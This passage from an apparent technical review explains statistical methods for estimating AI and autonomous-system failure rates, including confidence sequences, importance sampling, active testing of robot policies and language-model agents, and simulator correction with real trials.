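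$$\hat p_t\ \pm\ 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}} ,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed failure rate after $t$ trials. At 95% confidence, the margin is 10.2 percentage points after 400 trials and 2.1 after 10,000. An ordinary interval has margins of 4.9 and 1.0 points when the failure probability is one-half, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the width. Howard and colleagues recommend other versions in practice, which are somewhat narrower but have no such simple formula.

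The formula assumes the largest possible variance, so its intervals are wider than necessary when failures are uncommon. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives narrower intervals from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the failure probability could be $m$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each trial at odds that are fair if $m$ is correct. If $m$ is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject $m$ with 95% confidence if the gambler's wealth reaches 20. The confidence sequence is the set of values the tester hasn't rejected.

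In the rain example, $m$ is 10%. A gambler who bets as if the true failure rate were 5% multiplies their wealth by $0.95/0.90$, or 1.056, after each success and by $0.05/0.10$, or one-half, after each failure. Wealth reaches 20 after 56 successes in a row, compared with the 29 needed under a fixed plan, and each failure adds about 14 trials. The longer test lets the tester check after every trial and continue as long as they like, while the chance of ever making the false announcement stays below 5%.

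The 5% forecast works well only if the true rate is near 5%. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) gives a betting scheme for pass-or-fail data. The scheme needs no forecast of the rate and takes little computation per trial.

### From separate conditions to the average

Confidence sequences for separate conditions remain valid when the tester chooses conditions adaptively. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* proves this, assuming that the tester picks each condition before seeing the outcome there and that the average outcome in a condition doesn't change during the test.

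To be 95% sure that all four driving intervals are right at once, the tester can give each one an error probability of $5\%/4 = 1.25\%$. With a normal approximation and a fixed number of trials, this makes each interval 27% wider, and restoring the original width takes about 62% more trials. These increases grow slowly with the number of conditions. With 100 conditions, the intervals are 78% wider, and restoring the original width takes about three times as many trials.

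If every interval $[L_i,U_i]$ contains its condition's true failure rate, the average failure rate lies between $\sum_i w_iL_i$ and $\sum_i w_iU_i$. This combined interval is simple but wide, because it allows for the rates being all at their upper limits or all at their lower limits, whereas independent errors partly cancel. With Neyman's split of 400 trials, an ordinary 95% interval for the driving policy's average extends 1.7 percentage points on either side. The combined interval extends 4.2 points, and narrowing it to 1.7 would take about six times as many trials.

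The best split also changes, because the combined interval is narrowest when the number of trials in each condition is roughly proportional to $(w_i\sigma_i)^{2/3}$ instead of $w_i\sigma_i$. The 400 trials then divide into 141, 128, 92 and 39, so snow gets 39 instead of 23.

A tester who needs only the average can avoid most of these extra trials by drawing each trial's condition at random, applying inverse-probability weights, and building one confidence sequence from the weighted outcomes. In the paper's simulation with four conditions, the median number of trials needed to establish which of two systems was better was 4,520 with the best method based on separate sequences, 965 with trials drawn directly from the operational profile, and 765 when the draws also favoured more informative conditions. Separate sequences are worth the extra trials if someone will ask about individual conditions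 or later change the conditions' weights in the average.

*Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (Turner and Grünwald, 2023) presents a method between these two. It builds confidence sequences for count data that let information from one subpopulation guide data collection in another.

### When the model behind the choices is wrong

A contextual bandit often relies on a simple model of outcomes, and an error in that model can make the confidence intervals computed afterwards unreliable. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study LinUCB, which fits a linear model to each option and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. They show that if the true relationship isn't linear, LinUCB's choices may keep oscillating, or may settle on different rules in different runs of the same experiment. Estimates from such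 data need not follow a bell curve even in large samples, so the usual intervals can be wrong however long the test runs.

Suppose a tester uses such an algorithm to decide which of two software versions to run on each trip, given the weather and the light. If rain reduces reliability more in the dark than in daylight, a linear model without an interaction term is wrong, so its intervals may fail.

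Guo and Xu's remedy combines inverse-probability weighting with an algorithm whose choice probabilities are guaranteed to settle. The weighting keeps the estimate centred on the right value in large samples even if the model is wrong, and the settling makes the estimate approximately normal. An algorithm's probabilities settle if it bases its choices on summaries of the data that converge, and if a small change in those summaries changes the probabilities only slightly. Bandits that ignore context tend to have this property, as do rules that shift gradually from one option to another. LinUCB doesn't meet the second condition because it switches abruptly when two options are nearly tied.

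These intervals are valid only in large samples and don't account for repeated checking. If the tester estimates the coefficients of a linear model, a valid interval covers the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the failure rate, and that approximation may be far from the true rate on rainy nights.

### When there are no failures

A reliable policy may pass every trial. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

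$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\log 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. A policy that fails once in 2,000 trials on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent draws from the operational profile. If a car drives each of 30 routes 100 times and behaves much the same way on every repeat of a route, the 3,000 trips may provide little more information than 30 independent trips, and the upper limit would be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

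*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the accident rate that self-driving cars have to beat at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. This is close to the US rate of traffic deaths, and ordinary accidents are far more common. By the same rule, a car would need about 200 million miles without such an accident to show that it does better. Simulation alone doesn't solve the problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that estimating a failure rate near one in a billion may take billions of ordinary simulated runs.

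### Sampling towards likely failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing mostly where failures are likely and then reweighting, as in the earlier example of a tester who oversampled snow. If situation $x$ has a share $w(x)$ of deployment and a failure probability $p(x)$, and the tester picks it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate after $n$ trials has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)=\frac1n\left(\sum_x\frac{w(x)^2\,p(x)}{q(x)}-P^2\right),$$

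where $P$ is the true overall failure rate.

If the outcome in each situation is certain, as in many simulators, $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1. The best sampling distribution is then $q(x)=w(x)p(x)/P$, which samples only failures. Every run fails and has weight $P$, so the variance is zero. Nobody can do this without knowing $P$ and every failure in advance, but adaptive methods are designed to approximate it.

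Suppose all failures occur in dense fog, which makes up 1% of deployment, and the policy fails on 10% of trips there. The overall failure rate is then one in 1,000. With 3,000 trips drawn from deployment, the standard error is 58% of the true rate. If the tester runs half of the 3,000 trips in dense fog, the standard error falls to 8% of the true rate. Matching that with trips drawn from deployment would take about 158,000 trips.

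Now suppose the policy also fails on one in 2,000 trips outside fog, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true overall rate is then about 1.5 in 1,000. There is a 47% chance that the tester sees no failures in the 1,500 trips outside fog. In that case the estimate is still about one in 1,000, a third too low, and its apparent standard error is still about 8%.

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, found this problem in a test with three separate failure regions, where a standard adaptive method tended to miss one. In the hardest version, the method's average estimate over 50 runs was 24% away from the true value. The runs differed from one another by only about 7%, so a tester who repeated the analysis would have seen consistent results and little sign of the error. Their method starts with samples spread much more widely,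 which reduced the error to 8% but raised the variation between runs to 15%.

Arief and colleagues warn that standard diagnostic checks may not reveal such underestimates. They instead estimate an upper bound by learning a region that contains every failure, even if it also contains many successes. If the learned region is poor, the bound is too high, but not too low. This assumes that making conditions more severe never turns a failure into a success.

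### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combine importance sampling with a surrogate model. They fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results and use the operational profile to focus on situations that are likely to occur. Each round has three runs:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for new failure regions;
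- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how often each situation occurs.

For systems with deterministic outcomes, the estimated failure rate is the share of deployment conditions that the final surrogate labels as failures. The surrogate takes little compute to evaluate, so the researchers ran it on a grid of 250,000 points.

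They applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%. At that rate, 999 runs drawn at random from the operational profile would produce about six failures, whereas the method's 999 runs produced 571. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

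Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure rate, so the method's accuracy could be checked only on three artificial problems. After 999 runs on each, the estimates were within 1% of the true values. Spreading the runs uniformly gave errors of 5% to 26% with the same surrogate. The estimate for the runway detector has no confidence interval that allows for errors in the surrogate. A stable estimate can still be wrong if the surrogate has labelled a failure region as safe.

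In an experiment on a problem with two separate failure regions, the accuracy of the estimated failure rate depended heavily on exploration. With 90 runs, using all three kinds of run gave an average error of 3.6%, and exploration alone gave 4.4%. Testing only near predicted boundaries produced failures in 41% of runs, but the estimated failure rate was off by 94%. Finding many failures therefore doesn't show that a tester has found every important failure region.

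A tester can put an upper limit on this risk by drawing some runs at random from the operational profile. If none of $n$ such runs fails outside the known failure regions, the tester can be 95% sure that unknown regions add at most about $3/n$ to the overall failure rate. With 300 random runs, that limit is 1%, which is larger than the runway detector's entire estimated failure rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 random runs, as many as in the plain test, unless the tester assumes something about where failures can occur.

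## How many trials has adaptive testing saved in experiments?

Experiments that compare adaptive with random testing often find that adaptive testing needs 20% to 40% fewer trials. The reduction depends on what the tester wants to estimate and on whether random testing also uses a statistical model.

### Mapping a robot's performance

Liao and colleagues wanted to know a robot's score in every configuration. They fine-tuned an off-the-shelf policy, π0, for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, and gave partial credit for steps such as touching the block.

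After recording all 2,331 runs, the team simulated shorter tests by replaying the records. Whenever an algorithm selected a configuration, it received the score the robot had earned there. This let them repeat a 100-trial test several times without moving the robot, but replaying the records assumes that a second run in the same configuration would earn the same score.

Each active test began with 30 random trials to give the surrogate model initial data. The algorithm then chose the other 70 one at a time. The random tester drew all 100 trials at random but also fitted a surrogate model, so both testers could predict scores in untried configurations.

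Active testing typically matched the random tester's lowest root-mean-square error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. If the random tester needed all 100, 30 to 50 chosen trials achieved the same error as 70 random ones. At a minute per trial, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task.

The saving was larger, 50 to 65 trials, when measured by log-likelihood, which also measures how accurate a model's uncertainty estimates are. Taken literally, this means 5 to 20 chosen trials matched 70 random ones. Choosing better trials probably doesn't explain the whole saving, because the random tester always used a Gaussian process, while some of the active testers used neural networks, which did better on this measure.

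Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline, and some active methods only matched it. With three factors, 100 random trials cover the space fairly well, and the surrogate model predicts the results for untested configurations. Random and active testing each ran only about an eighth of the configurations, so much of the saving over a full evaluation comes from the model rather than the choice of trials. But active testing gave more consistent results across repeats, which helps someone who will run the test only once.

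### When changing tasks is expensive

Liao and colleagues' algorithm ignores the time it takes to raise a table or move a camera. Anwar and colleagues included such costs in a study of several policies on many tasks. Their algorithm picks the policy $i$ and task $j$ with the largest

$$a(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)}{\lambda\,c_{\text{switch}}(j)+1}.$$

Here $I(i,j)$ is the BALD score, the information a trial is expected to give about the surrogate model's parameters. The cost of switching from the current task to task $j$ is $c_{\text{switch}}(j)$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost.

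Suppose another trial on the current task would yield 0.10 bits, while a trial on a new task would yield 0.25 bits at a switching cost of 2. With $\lambda=1$, the scores are 0.10 and 0.083, so the tester stays. With $\lambda=0.5$, the new task scores 0.125, so the tester switches.

One way to set $\lambda$ is from the costs. Anwar and colleagues ran three trials per selection at a cost of 0.5 each, so a selection cost $1.5+c_{\text{switch}}$ in total. Dividing the information by that total ranks the options in the same order as the formula with $\lambda=2/3$, and the new task would rank narrowly ahead.

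They replayed recorded results from four datasets:

| Dataset | Policies | Tasks | Outcome | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER (real robots) | 5 | 81 | Task progress | 1 for new objects, 2 for a new type of task |
| OpenVLA (real robots) | 4 | 29 | Success or failure | 1 for a new task, 3 for a different robot |
| MetaWorld policies (simulated) | 10 | 50 | Reward or success | 1 for a new main object |
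| MetaWorld checkpoints (simulated) | 11 versions of one policy | 50 | Reward or success | 1 for a new main object |

The HAMSTER records contain only one run per policy-task pair, so the replay drew outcomes from a bell curve around that run's score, with an assumed spread.

At the same total cost, choosing trials by information gave clearly better estimates of each pair's average outcome than choosing them at random, though the study gives no single percentage for the improvement. The gain in log-likelihood was usually marginal, whereas Liao and colleagues found a large one. Anwar and colleagues used the same kind of network for every strategy, so their smaller gain supports the suspicion that different surrogate models explain part of the earlier result.

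On the two real-robot datasets, setting up a task once and testing every policy on it generally took less effort than choosing each policy-task pair separately, even when the task was chosen at random. There were only four or five policies to test, so running them all took little effort compared with repeatedly rearranging the scene.

The formula scores only the next selection, so it counts all the effort of switching to a new task against the first selection there. A road tester who has to drive for a day to find snow would normally run many trips there. The formula could rule out the drive because one trip wouldn't justify it, even though twenty would.

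### Estimating the average score of a language model or agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test each new version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The study used 287 earlier runs to learn how hard each question was, then tried to predict the full score of each of 287 later runs from only some of the questions.

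Their simpler adaptive method gives each version of the agent one ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta_i$. The chance of passing question $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta_i)}}.$$

The method selects the question with the largest $p_i(1-p_i)$, the one whose chance of a pass is closest to 50%, and re-estimates $\theta$ after each answer. The pass rate on these questions would be a poor estimate of the full score, so the method adds the observed passes to the predicted $p_i$ for every remaining question and divides by 519. A second version allows several abilities, so an agent can be good at one kind of question and bad at another.

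The next table also includes a fixed subset of questions, one from each difficulty group. Errors are in percentage points, and the values in the last column are interpolated between the reported results for random testing.

| Method | Error with 100 questions | Error with 200 questions | Random questions needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 200 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | about 260 |
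| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | about 265 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | about 330 |

The best method saved about 130 questions out of 330, or 39%. The fixed subset, which doesn't adapt, saved nearly half as many. With 75 or fewer questions, the one-ability method did worse than random testing. At 50 questions its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random testing, probably because it had to predict the other 469 answers from a rough estimate of ability.

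The savings also depend on the earlier runs, which contain up to 149,000 question results. A team testing its first agent would have no such records. She and Lin's developers deployed the fixed subsets rather than the adaptive test, because the agent can answer fixed questions in parallel, while an adaptive test needs each answer to select the next question.

Asgari and colleagues show that choosing tasks selectively without correcting for the unasked questions can give larger errors than choosing them at random. One method picks tasks that about half of other agents pass and reports the raw pass rate. On the benchmark of 500 programming problems, its median error with 100 tasks was 12.6 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. The method that picked the tasks that looked hardest was off by 25.8 points.

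Their best method for this benchmark groups tasks by features such as the code repository and the length of the description, then takes one task from each group in turn. Its error was 1.8 points. Random selection would have needed roughly 230 tasks to match that. However, all 13 agents faced the same 100 tasks, so the result could owe something to one lucky subset. On a competitive-programming benchmark the same method had an error of 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. Within each group it takes the longest tasks first, and these may be unusually hard. (All of Asgari and colleagues' methods choose tasks before the agent runs, so none is adaptive in the sense used here.)

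Finding the right answer for a test input can take more effort than running the model on it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models on text classification using as few labels as possible. It used a second language model, shown a few labelled examples, as a surrogate to predict the loss on each input. The method samples each input with a probability proportional to its predicted loss, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

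Across four datasets, four versions of the model and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32%. Squared error falls roughly as $1/n$ under random testing, so this is equivalent to about 32% fewer labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. Since the surrogate stays fixed after the first examples, later results don't influence which inputs the method picks.

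The method did badly when it used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to test a model of the same size on film reviews. Many labels in that dataset were wrong, including 75% of those for the 45 examples on which the tested model had the highest losses. The problem disappeared once the researchers removed a larger set of high-loss examples. Both models probably gave the correct answer confidently on the mislabelled examples, so the surrogate predicted almost no loss and the method rarely sampled them. When it did sample one, the wrong label produced a large loss with a large weight. An unexpected failure on a clear day could distort a driving test in the same way.

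In earlier work, Yu and colleagues tested an image classifier on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection, which they divided into ten equal groups by the classifier's confidence. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm chose which group to label next. Its estimates were much more precise than those from random sampling when labels were few, but the difference became less noticeable as labels were added. The variances of both methods fall as $1/n$, so the absolute gap must shrink even if the percentage saving stays the same. Yu and colleagues don't report how many labels the algorithm saved.

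### Ranking several agents

A tester who only needs to know which agent is better can tolerate errors that affect all agents equally. In She and Lin's study, ranking runs with 200 random questions put about 8.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.4% for the one-ability adaptive method.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared many ranking algorithms. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives both scores and updates its ranking. The simplest algorithm picks the tasks and agents at random and ranks agents by their average score. With eight artificial agents and 50 fairly similar tasks, it had an average of 0.2% of agent pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.7% for a bandit that favoured high-scoring agents.

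On records of eight agents playing 57 Atari games, random testing with simple averaging came last, putting 26% of pairs of agents in the wrong order, compared with 0.8% for the best method. After an initial pass through every agent and game, the best method also chose its tests at random. It did better because it counted which agent won each comparison instead of averaging scores. The methods were also judged against the ranking that agreed best with the rankings in the separate games, which averaging scores may never reproduce, however many trials the tester runs.

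Only a few of the algorithms chose tasks adaptively. One drew most of its tasks from a small set that represented the rest, and it did best when the agents' rankings differed greatly across the artificial tasks. It also used a method other than simple averaging to combine results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing tasks.

### Failures per trial and per dollar

The gains are usually larger when the aim is to find failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's search of airline scenarios is one example. In another, Asgari and colleagues selected programming tasks that looked hard and found nearly twice as many failures as with random selection.

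However, the hard tasks also cost more to run. Running the selected 100 cost $80 and produced 53.0 failures, while running a random 100 cost $45 and produced 27.4. Selection therefore raised the number of failures per dollar from 0.61 to 0.66, an improvement of only 9%. A saving measured in trials can greatly overstate the saving in money.

### When the savings should be large

For an average failure rate, the possible saving depends mainly on how unequal the conditions are. Let $\bar\sigma=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i$ be the average standard deviation, weighted by deployment. Compared with fixed trials in proportion to deployment, Neyman allocation with known variances saves the fraction

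$$1-\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2}{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}$$

of the trials. The numerator is the variance of the $\sigma_i$ themselves, so there is nothing to save if outcomes are equally variable everywhere.

Suppose an agent handles two equally common kinds of task and fails on 20% of one and 50% of the other. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.5, so the best possible saving in trials is about 1%. If the failure rates are 1% and 50%, the saving rises to 31%. For the driving policy, it is 33%, or 46% compared with random trips. A real tester would save less because they don't know the variances.

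Similarity between conditions lets a surrogate model predict untried conditions, but a random tester can use the same model. Choosing trials helps most when the model would otherwise miss something important, such as a small region where all the failures occur. In Moss and colleagues' artificial problems, for example, chosen runs gave much more accurate estimates of the failure rate than uniformly spread runs with the same surrogate. Liao and colleagues expect active testing to help more when there are more factors and wider ranges, but they haven't tested this.

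Whether saving trials justifies the extra work of adaptive testing depends on how much time and effort each trial takes. Cutting 30 trials from a tabletop test saves half an hour, while cutting 30 winter road trips could save weeks. Road tests also combine rare failures with very unequal conditions, so they should be among the better uses of adaptive testing. But the vehicle experiments by Zanette, Katz, Moss and their colleagues ran in simulators, where changing the weather or the approach angle takes almost no effort. Their savings are in simulated runs and don't include the time a road test would spend waiting for snow.

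### Harm, context and guarantees

The results above for robots, language models, game-playing agents and image classifiers come from seven studies, none of which used a contextual bandit in the strict sense. Yu and colleagues and Lanctot and colleagues used bandits without context. Liao and colleagues, Anwar and colleagues, and She and Lin chose trials for the information they would provide. Berrada and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues used selection rules that they didn't update as results came in. Spieker and Gotlieb did use a contextual bandit in their image tests, but to find failures.

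Yu and colleagues came closest to testing a theoretical guarantee. They plotted their algorithms' regret against an oracle that knew the variances, but didn't estimate how fast the regret fell. Berrada and colleagues checked a method that has no theoretical proof and estimates the error of a single test. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean squared error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% in most tests with at least 100 labels. The other five studies didn't test a regret bound.

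None of the seven studies measured how much harm was avoided. Anwar and colleagues treated a failed run as no more burdensome than a successful one, though they acknowledge that someone has to clean up when a robot spills milk. Fewer trials don't necessarily mean less harm. In the driving example, Neyman allocation matches the precision of random trips with far fewer trials but more failures.

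## Does the estimate hold when deployment differs from testing?

The estimates so far assume that deployment matches the operational profile used to plan the trials. Suppose the operator of the driving policy moves to a colder city, where snow makes up 20% of trips instead of 2% and clear days make up 52% instead of 70%. If the failure probability in each condition stays the same, the average failure rate becomes

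$$0.52\times0.01+0.20\times0.10+0.08\times0.30+0.20\times0.50=0.149,$$

more than twice the original 6.1%. A tester who kept separate results for each condition can calculate the new average without running another trial. A tester who recorded only the overall failure rate can't.

However, the new estimate is much less certain because the tester chose the trials for the old profile. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for four ways to divide 400 trials.

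| Plan | Clear, rain, night, snow | Error, old profile | Error, new profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, old profile | 158, 136, 83, 23 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| Same, with 50 trials reserved for snow | 147, 126, 77, 50 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Neyman, new profile | 83, 97, 59, 161 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

With the first plan, snow accounts for 88% of the new estimate's variance, because it now makes up a fifth of all trips but was tested in only 23 trials. Another 83 snow trials would reduce the error to 1.24 points. A tester who expects the profile to change can avoid most of the problem by dividing trials equally from the start.

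Reweighting also fails if the mix of situations within a condition changes. If downpours make up a third of rainy trips in the new city instead of a sixth, the failure rate in rain rises from 10% to 18%, and reweighting for the share of rainy trips doesn't correct for this.

### Conditions that vary or are only partly known

Actual operating conditions may differ from those the operator planned for. The drone in the earlier example keeps an acceptable average distance from the wall in winds up to 10 m/s. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a forecast of 9 m/s leaves a 16% chance that the wind will be too strong. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of acceptable wind needs a forecast below about 8.3 m/s.

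Iwazaki, Inatsu and Takeuchi (2019), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Finding Reliable Level Set under Input Uncertainty*, adapt level set estimation, which sorts conditions by whether they meet a threshold, to this problem. Their method approves a planned condition $x$ if the actual condition $s$ has a high enough probability of meeting the threshold. A Gaussian process gives the probability $\Phi_s$ that performance at $s$ is acceptable. If $g(s\mid x)$ describes how actual conditions vary around $x$, the estimate and a bound on its variance are

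$$m(x)=\int\Phi_s\,g(s\mid x)\,ds,\qquad \gamma^2(x)=\int\Phi_s(1-\Phi_s)\,g(s\mid x)\,ds .$$

Iwazaki and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no approved condition falls short of the required probability by more than a chosen tolerance, and no rejected condition exceeds it by more than that tolerance. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is correct and uses intervals of $m(x)\pm\sqrt{N/\delta}\,\gamma(x)$ for $N$ conditions. With 100 conditions and 95% confidence, the multiplier $\sqrt{N/\delta}$ is about 45. To get within 10 percentage points, the model would have to classify each plausible condition as acceptable or unacceptable with a probability of about 99.9995%. Iwazaki and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 in their experiments. They also prove that testing eventually ends, but give no limit on the number of trials.

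Ignoring variation around the planned condition can lead to wrong approvals that more trials don't correct. In an experiment with power plant data, the share of approved conditions that were truly reliable approached 100% with a method that accounted for this variation, but not with methods that treated the planned condition as exact.

A trial may also run under a different condition from the one the tester intended. *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty* (Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for choosing between cheap, imprecise trials and expensive, precise ones. It compares how many conditions per unit of cost each type of trial is expected to classify as above or below a reliability threshold. The method works only if the tester records the condition that actually occurred, such as the measured wind speed.

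When nobody knows how conditions will vary, a tester can plan for the worst profile within a chosen distance of a reference profile. Suppose each condition's share of trips may differ from the reference, with the absolute differences totaling at most $\epsilon$. In the worst profile, $\epsilon/2$ of the trips move from the safest condition to the most dangerous one. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the driving policy's average failure rate could rise from 6.1% to 11%.

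Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2021), in *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation*, apply this idea to settings the operator controls, such as a car's top speed. For a setting $x$ and an environment $w$, let $f(x,w)$ be the performance score and $h$ the lowest acceptable score. The method approves $x$ if

$$F(x)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal A}\ \sum_w \mathbb 1[f(x,w)>h]\,p(w)$$

exceeds a required share $\alpha$, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of plausible profiles. For example, suppose that at 60 km/h the car performs acceptably in environments that make up 97% of the reference profile. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst-case share is 92%, so an operator who requires 95% would have to lower the speed.

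The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every approved setting has $F(x)$ of at least $\alpha-\xi$ and every rejected one has $F(x)$ of at most $\alpha+\xi$, where $\xi$ is a chosen tolerance. This again assumes that the Gaussian process model is correct. There is also a bound on the number of trials, but it exceeds $10^{18}$ for 2,500 combinations of setting and environment, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.05. The guarantee also doesn't cover profiles outside $\mathcal A$. The move to the colder city changes the shares by a total of 0.36, so the guarantee would not cover it if the tester had allowed for a change of only 0.2.

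### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator may rank policies correctly but still give the wrong failure rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real success rates across robot policies correlated at 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, but the simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations, but its simulated scores were slightly too high.

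A tester can estimate such errors by running some trips both on the road and in the simulator. Let $F_i$ and $G_i$ be the real and simulated outcomes of trip $i$, with $n$ such pairs, and let $G'_j$ be the outcomes of $k$ trips run only in the simulator. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k G'_j .$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and choosing $\beta$ to minimise the variance gives the method of control variates. Like the model-based correction described earlier, this estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided $\beta$ is fixed in advance and both sets of trips come from the operational profile.

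For example, suppose the car fails on 4% of 10,000 simulated trips. On 100 paired trips, it fails ten times on the road and six times in the simulator. With $\beta=1$, the corrected estimate is $4+(10-6)=8$%. If the six simulated failures are on trips that also failed on the road, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the real trips alone. If they are on trips that succeeded on the road, the standard error is 4.0 points, which is worse than using the real trips alone.

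Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best $\beta$, the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. In their test of a self-driving system at intersections, the correlation for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. With 781 extra simulated events, 138 paired events gave the same precision as 807 real ones. For a walking robot with a correlation of 0.07, the simulator hardly helped.

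In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot arm on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm's policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. For 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score, which ranges from 0 to 1, from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%.

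A second policy, π0, handled objects placed in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions but couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easier ones.

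A high average correlation between simulated and real results can hide serious disagreement in particular conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies in 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated runs. For one simulator, the correlation across policies averaged 0.725, but it was 0.987 when the instructions changed and only 0.241 when the lighting or image quality changed.

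The problem is worst when the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts every failure of the driving policy on clear days, in rain and at night, but never shows a failure in snow because it doesn't model ice. The correlation over the original profile is still 0.91. A sample of 100 paired trips has a 37% chance of including no real snow failure, in which case the real and simulated results match and the correction is zero. In the colder city, the simulator alone would give a failure rate of 4.9% instead of 14.9%.

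The tester can run paired trials in every condition and correct the simulator's estimate for each one separately, but this requires real trials in snow. If snow is too dangerous to test in, the simulator's error there remains unknown.

### Updated policies and missing conditions

A software update changes the policy under test, so earlier results may no longer apply. Testers can reuse the operational profile if the update doesn't change where people use the system, but reusing the old failure rates requires stronger assumptions.

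If a policy picks one action from a short list, the tester can reuse results collected under the old policy through inverse-probability weighting. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) explains the main assumption, which is that the old policy chose actions using only the recorded context and unrelated randomness. If an airline agent also relied on a customer's tone of voice, which isn't in the records, the reweighted estimate could be wrong. The method also assumes that each action is still as likely to fail as before.

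Old records lose value quickly as the updated policy diverges from the old one. In the earlier airline example, if an update raises the share of customers who get refunds from 10% to 12%, one new trial is worth about 1.2 old records. If it raises the share to 50%, one new trial is worth about 5.4.

The driving policy makes too many decisions per trip for this reweighting. If replaying a recorded trip shows that the new software would have taken the same action every time, the recorded outcome still applies. But the tester can't discard the other trips, because the two versions may disagree most often in difficult situations. The tester has to run new trials for those trips, at least in a simulator.

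Luo and colleagues suggest using an earlier policy's results as the control variate instead of simulated ones. This requires matching new trials to old ones, and it helps only if the matched outcomes are correlated, but the two policies don't have to behave alike.

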